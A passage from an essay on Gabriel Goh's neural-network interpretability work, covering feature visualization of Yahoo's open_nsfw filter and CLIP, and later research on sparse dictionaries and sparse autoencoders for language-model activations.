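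More recent work treats this as a trade-off. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that visualizations can fail by looking unnatural to people or by failing to activate the feature they are supposed to explain. Instead of searching for one best image, they draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(β a(x)),

where p(x) is how likely x is as a natural image, a(x) is the activation and β sets the balance. With β = 0 the samples are just natural images, and a larger β favours activation over naturalness. Because p(x) multiplies everything, an image that the prior rules out never appears, however strongly it would activate the network. Goh's generator imposes a similar limit, since the search can't show him anything the generator is unable to draw. His images at least pass the test of activation, because he reports their scores.

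Researchers were still working on the naturalness problem in 2025. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) say that traditional methods often produce artifacts and repetitive patterns, and they guide the search with statistics from real images. *DEXTER* (2025) tests whether methods find known faults, which Goh's post does not do. It compares methods on 30 classes of image, 15 of which are already known to have misleading features that a classifier may rely on, such as a typical background. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) still uses the basic loop of changing a code, decoding it and looking at the result, and applies it to features inside diffusion models, a newer type of image generator.

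Goh's pictures suggest a similar check for open_nsfw. If scenery lowers the score, the filter should be less likely to catch a pornographic photograph with rolling hills in the background. Goh remarked that most pornography doesn't have a Thomas Kinkade painting in the background, which makes scenery "a fair heuristic" in practice, but he doesn't report trying this check. Compton's finding about red lips was less visually striking, but it concerned real photographs, and Clarifai learned from it which training pictures to add.

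### Reception

In its list of October's top Reddit posts, KDnuggets called the images "oddly disturbing" but assured readers that this was real research. Gizmodo Australia treated the work as a joke and suggested that Yahoo's network had "a wee bit of an obsession". That misreads the result, because a search for the highest score on a working pornography filter should find genitals, and it would have been more worrying if it had found red lips.

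The art and research project Possible Bodies made two zines out of the work, *sfw* (2017) and *nsfw* (2017), and distributed them at The Influencers festival in Barcelona. Both credit Goh as a contributor. *sfw* objects to the idea that the opposite of a close-up pornographic image is a distant pastoral landscape. It also argues that "safe" in the label means safe for an employee who wants to keep their job, in a workplace where algorithms treat sexual content as unsafe.

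The first objection is weaker than it looks, because some kind of image has to score lowest on any filter that gives a single score. The landscapes therefore don't show that anyone at Yahoo thought of nature as the opposite of sex. The point about the label is better, because Yahoo acknowledges in its documentation that what is objectionable depends on context, but the network's only input is the image.

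### Faceted feature visualization

Goh returned to this kind of search at OpenAI, as research lead on *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). The team studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text from the internet, and found neurons that respond to one subject in many forms. A Spider-Man neuron, for instance, responds to photographs of the costumed hero, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Another neuron mainly detects pornographic content, and the team found that it also helps to represent arousal.

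Neurons like these are difficult to visualize because a single image can't easily show everything they respond to. The search tends to either overlay several forms or show only one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had pointed out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) that existing techniques wrongly assumed each neuron detects only one type of feature. Goh's solution, faceted feature visualization, lets the researcher choose a theme, such as faces or architecture, and steers the search towards it.

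The method starts with a collection of images on the theme. A simple linear classifier, called a probe, learns to tell them from generic natural images using the activations of one of CLIP's lower layers, which gives a weight for each unit in that layer. Write g(x) for the layer's activations, f for the rest of the computation up to the chosen neuron, and w for the probe's weights. The search then maximises

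f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) ),

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The first term is the neuron's activation, as in ordinary activation maximisation. The second rewards activity that fits the theme, but only in units that also affect the neuron.

Suppose the lower layer has just two units, with activations (2, 3), and the probe gives both a weight of 1. The simpler term wᵀg(x) would be 2 + 3 = 5. If the gradient is (0.5, 0), the second unit has no effect on the neuron, and Goh's term is 2 · 0.5 + 3 · 0 = 1. Increasing the second unit doesn't raise this term, so the search is less likely to draw a face unrelated to the neuron. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, this version gives far better images than the simpler one, and the team believes the filtering is why. With the face theme, neurons for different emotions produce images of smiling, crying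 and wide-eyed, shocked faces.

The 2021 method resembles Goh's 2016 work. In both, he leaves the network's weights unchanged, follows gradients to an image, and adds a second learned component to make the result readable. His search for pornographic beaches also combined a target with a theme, using places-CNN where the later method uses a probe. But the 2021 paper doesn't cite his open_nsfw post. It credits Chris Olah's technique for getting varied images of the same neuron as the immediate starting point.

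A version of the objection about generators applies here too. Someone who asks for faces will tend to get faces, so the picture can't show that the neuron responds more strongly to faces than to other things. The 2021 team also relied on real images. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and labelled them without seeing the activations. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Images that activated it less strongly included people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, and a search for the strongest response would have missed them.

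## Testing and scaling the sparse-sum idea after 2016

Goh ended *Decoding The Thought Vector* with questions he couldn't answer. He asked whether the sparse structure comes from the data or the network's design, and whether it exists at every layer or only in the vector between an encoder and a decoder. He also asked whether a sparse sum is really how the network stores information or just an approximation, and how a decoder would read one. Researchers have since made progress on all four questions, mostly by studying language models, and Goh took part in some of the work.

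### Where the sums come from

Goh's precedent for sparse sums was the work on word vectors by Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. A word like "tie" has one vector but several meanings, such as a piece of clothing, a drawn match and the act of tying. Its vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate meanings would have:

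v(tie) ≈ α₁ · v(clothing) + α₂ · v(drawn match) + α₃ · v(tying).

Arora and colleagues call this "linear superposition" and explain it with a mathematical model of text, in which a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the average vector of the words around it. If 70% of the uses of "tie" refer to clothing and 30% to matches, the average over all uses is 0.7 times the clothing average plus 0.3 times the match average. A linear function keeps these proportions, so the vector for "tie" is a sum of the vectors for its two meanings, weighted by how often people use each one.

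To test this, they merged random pairs of words in Wikipedia into artificial ambiguous words and compared the new vectors with the predicted ones. For one standard type of word vector, the cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000.

Finding the meanings of a real word is harder, because infinitely many sums produce the same vector. The researchers therefore looked for about 2,000 atoms that all words share, so the clothing atom in "tie" also has to help make up "shoe" and "jacket". According to *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), five atoms per word were enough to represent English word senses about as well as a competent non-native speaker.

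So the sums in word vectors come from the data. But this explanation doesn't cover Goh's networks, which produce a separate vector for each photograph instead of averaging over many uses.

Elhage and colleagues showed another way that sums can arise. Their tiny networks rebuild the list of features x from its compressed form Wx:

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b).

The researchers had made up the features, so unlike Goh, they knew the correct decomposition. When each of five features was absent 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions in its two dimensions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version without the max function kept only the two most important features, however rare they were.

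A short calculation shows why the pentagon works. Suppose the five directions have a squared length of 1.45 and every entry of b is −0.45. The dot product of two neighbouring directions is 0.31 · 1.45 = 0.45, and for directions further apart it is negative. If only one feature is present, with a value of 1, its output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its neighbours get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the max function sets the other two outputs, which are negative, to 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both present with a value of 1, their outputs are 0 and the feature between them gets 0.45. When each feature is present only 10% of the time, two or more occur together in about 8% of inputs, so such mistakes are rare.

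In these small networks, the structure appears only when features are rare in the data and the network has a nonlinear function to clean up the interference. Goh had suspected that the activation function might matter.

The first version of the paper doesn't cite Goh's post. In it, Elhage and colleagues credit earlier speculation about superposition to "Softmax Linear Units" (2022) and "Zoom In" (2020), which Goh co-wrote. That line of research began with neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and superposition was a possible explanation for them. In the current web version, Elhage and colleagues instead name Arora's work as the earliest reference they know of, and say that Goh generalised the idea to other kinds of vectors and explored it in more detail. They describe the research on neurons as a parallel development. They clearly recognise that Goh had the idea early, but this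 isn't evidence that his post led to the paper. He did contribute detailed feedback, which they acknowledge in the current version.

*Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* was influenced much more directly. Its researchers cite both Arora and Goh for their procedure and used the same K-SVD software as Goh. To score an atom, they measured how far the words of one sentence would have to move in a space of word vectors to become the words of another, then averaged over pairs of sentences that use the atom. The scores mostly agreed with their own judgment. An atom shared by captions about things lying on other things, such as a cat on a suitcase, scored −2.32, while unrelated sentences usually scored below −3. But the measure ignores very common words, so an atom shared by sentences beginning with "there is a" scored only −3.47, even though its meaning was obvious.

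Some of the autoencoders they trained to be sparse kept only the k largest numbers in the middle layer and set the rest to zero, a rule Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. With k = 15, the correlation with people's ratings of how related two sentences are was 0.55, much closer to the original vectors' result than to K-SVD's. A network can evidently work well with sparse vectors if training forces it to, but ordinary training seems not to have made these vectors as sparse as K-SVD assumed.

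### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked for atoms in a small language model with a sparse autoencoder instead of K-SVD. Its input is a vector z of the model's activations. An encoder computes the weights f, and a dictionary D turns them back into an approximation of z:

f = max(0, W(z − c) + b),  ẑ = Df + c,

where b and c are learned offsets. Training adjusts everything together by gradient descent to minimise

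‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N).

The second term penalises large weights and drives most weights to zero. The autoencoder differs from K-SVD mainly in that it computes all of a vector's weights in one pass through a single layer, rather than searching for them step by step. This takes much less compute, so Bricken and colleagues could train on 8 billion vectors of 512 activations each, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms.

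The penalty also makes the weights too small. If z is twice an atom of length 1, and no other atom is involved, the weight f that minimises (2 − f)² + λf is 2 − λ/2, when it should be 2.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, Makhzani and Frey's rule of keeping the k largest weights and setting the others to zero. The paper's list of contributions credits Goh, a co-author, with suggesting TopK. *Llama Scope* (2024) later adopted the team's method for Llama-3.1-8B.

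With TopK, the researcher chooses the number of atoms, k, directly, as Goh did in his 2016 experiments. TopK selects all the atoms at once and doesn't refit their weights, unlike orthogonal matching pursuit. When Gao and colleagues refitted the weights afterwards, as K-SVD does, the reconstructions improved noticeably. They cite Goh's 2016 post in the first sentence of their paper but don't say whether his suggestion grew out of that post.

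Their largest autoencoder had 16 million atoms and was trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Many atoms in such autoencoders can stop activating, up to 90% in some of the team's tests. To prevent this, the team set the encoder's starting weights to those of the dictionary with rows and columns swapped, and also trained the inactive atoms to reconstruct the remaining error. Only 7% of atoms were inactive in the GPT-4 run.

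To measure how much information the atoms had captured, the team replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions and ran the rest of the model as usual. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation, so even 16 million atoms left out a lot that GPT-4 uses. The team preferred this comparison to an older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The autoencoder scores 98.2% on the older measure, but zeroing a whole layer is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

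The atoms' meanings were also less clear than their strongest examples suggested. Gao's team says a large fraction of randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, don't yet fit a single meaning. The sentence vectors had the same problem in 2018. Descriptions can also be too broad. One feature from earlier research responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every "stop" still got a high score. The team also thinks a fixed k is probably not ideal, because it forces every token to use the same number of atoms.

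### Other layers, and how good the approximation is

Sparse sums also apply outside encoder–decoder networks. In the 2021 study of CLIP, Goh and his co-authors wrote emotions as short sums of neurons. Boredom, for example, was a relaxing neuron plus a grumpy one, and jealousy was success plus grumpy. The network's existing neurons served as the dictionary, so the team only needed to find the weights.

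Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of GPT-2 small, an older language model, using dictionaries of 32,768 atoms with k = 32. No layer was best in every way. Atoms from early layers were easier to describe as patterns of words. Atoms from later layers were better at picking out known properties, such as the language of a text, and removing one affected fewer of the model's predictions. Replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions did more damage in later layers.

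An autoencoder, like K-SVD, will return a dictionary for any data, so success at every layer doesn't prove that the sums are real. As a control, Gao's team trained autoencoders on random noise with 768 dimensions, about as many as GPT-2's activations have. The error fell in proportion to N^−0.04 for noise and about N^−0.26 for GPT-2, where N is the number of atoms. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes about 3% of the error for noise and 16% for GPT-2, not counting any error that remains however large the dictionary gets. This shows that GPT-2's activations have structure that a larger dictionary can capture.

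The team's formulas fitted much better with a constant error term, which suggests that some error remains however many atoms the dictionary has. This surprised them, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. With unlimited atoms and k = 1, every possible vector could have its own atom, which would be perfectly accurate but explain nothing. Their best guess is that activations mix more and less structured components, possibly including pure noise. If so, the answer to Goh's question is that sparse sums are an approximation, but one that captures something real about the network.

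### Whether the network can read the atoms

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before choosing the sparse autoencoder. They doubted that those methods could handle enough data, and they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong". Finding the sparsest sum exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case, and a neural network certainly doesn't do this every time it runs. A powerful search might therefore find atoms that the network's later layers can't detect. The decomposition would then describe the vector correctly but misrepresent what the network does with it.

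The three atoms from the earlier example, right = (1, 0), up = (0, 1) and slant = (0.6, 0.8), illustrate the concern. Suppose a single layer uses them as its weights. For the vector 2 · slant, the dot products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so an offset of −1.7 correctly leaves only slant. For 1 · slant, they are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the same layer outputs nothing. Orthogonal matching pursuit gets both right because nothing remains after it subtracts slant's contribution.

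Goh's post mentions an idea that makes the gap smaller. He cites Gregor and colleagues for the hypothesis that a decoder runs a sparse-coding algorithm, at least for one step. A common algorithm of this type repeats the update

x ← max(0, x + η(Dᵀ(z − Dx) − λ)),

where η is the size of the step. The term z − Dx is the part of the vector that the current weights x don't explain. Multiplying it by Dᵀ compares it with every atom, and λ sets the threshold. Starting from x = 0, the first step is max(0, ηDᵀz − ηλ), which is an ordinary network layer and has the same form as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. More steps correspond to more layers.

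Gregor and LeCun proposed in 2010 to train the weights of such layers so that a few steps could replace many. In the example, the layer could detect "right" with the weights (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0). These weights give 1 for the atom right and 0 for any amount of slant, so they already include the subtraction.

A network with several layers after the vector could therefore extract more from it than a sparse autoencoder finds in one pass. K-SVD is also less powerful than the objection implies, since its search is greedy and doesn't solve the NP-hard problem either. But Gregor and LeCun trained their layers specifically for sparse coding, and a captioning network may not learn to do the same. Goh suggested looking for groups of activations in the decoder that match particular atoms.

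Removing atoms is a more direct test, because removing an atom that the network can't use shouldn't have a specific effect on its output. Gao and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small. Removing one atom affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible predictions over the next several tokens, compared with 60% for removing one of the model's own dimensions. This is good evidence that the model responds to those atoms individually. But they came from a sparse autoencoder, so addressing the concern about K-SVD would require the same test on K-SVD's atoms.

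### K-SVD at a larger scale

In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) sped up K-SVD so that it could handle large datasets. They estimate that standard K-SVD would need over 30 days to learn 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million vectors of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Their version takes about 8 minutes. It computes the dot products between all pairs of atoms once and reuses them, updates many atoms in parallel, and processes the vectors in batches of 65,536. It also uses a simpler search that doesn't refit the earlier weights each time it adds an atom.

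| Work | Method | Vectors used | Atoms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* | K-SVD | roughly 500,000 per dataset | 2,000 |
| Bricken and colleagues | Sparse autoencoder with penalty | 8 billion | 512 to 131,072 |
| Gao and colleagues | Sparse autoencoder with TopK | 40 billion | up to 16 million |
| Valentin and colleagues | DB-KSVD | 2.6 million | 4,096 and 16,384 |

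This answers the objection only in part, because Bricken's team used about 3,000 times as many vectors. Valentin and colleagues saw no improvement from more data in their own checks, but they say it's unclear whether millions of vectors are enough. According to a known lower bound, the number of vectors needed also grows at least with the square of the number of atoms, so 16 million atoms would require far more vectors.

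SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, measures, among other things, how well the language model works with the reconstructions and whether single atoms predict known properties. At the sizes tested, DB-KSVD, a version of K-SVD, beat the basic sparse autoencoder on nearly every measure and was competitive with newer types. It fell behind on autointerpretability, which measures how well a short description of an atom fits the text that activates it.

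The researchers suspect that overlapping atoms are the reason. Some pairs in the DB-KSVD dictionary were almost identical, with dot products close to 1. When the researchers learned the atoms in groups, fitting each group to what the previous groups had left unexplained, the overlaps shrank and the descriptions improved, though two other scores got slightly worse.

Even a perfect dictionary has to contain some overlap. For N atoms in n dimensions, the largest dot product μ between two atoms is at least

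√((N − n) / (n(N − 1))).

Gemma-2-2B's vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so with 4,096 atoms μ is at least 0.014, and the guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit covers sums of at most 36 atoms. Valentin's team used sums of 20, 40 and 80 atoms, and the last two exceed that limit. For the 2018 sentence vectors, with 500 dimensions and 2,000 atoms, the limit is 13, and that study always used more. Both teams still found useful atoms when their sums exceeded these worst-case limits.

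Since two very different methods got similar scores, Valentin's team suggests that both may be close to the best possible result. That would be encouraging for sparse dictionaries, but the scores could also be similar because both methods assume that a vector is a sparse sum. If that assumption is only partly true, both would run into the same limit.

The team also tested image vectors, which are closer to Goh's experiments. On 768-dimensional vectors from the vision model DINOv2-B, with k = 32, DB-KSVD explained 81.7% of the variation and the sparse autoencoder 79.4%. Their autointerpretability scores were almost equal, at 0.802 and 0.797, but the autoencoder was better when a single atom had to predict a known category (0.932 against 0.893). On 384-dimensional vectors from a smaller version of the model, DB-KSVD's lead in the first two measures was considerably larger. K-SVD may therefore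 be a sensible choice for vectors as short as the 512-number vectors in Goh's caption experiment.
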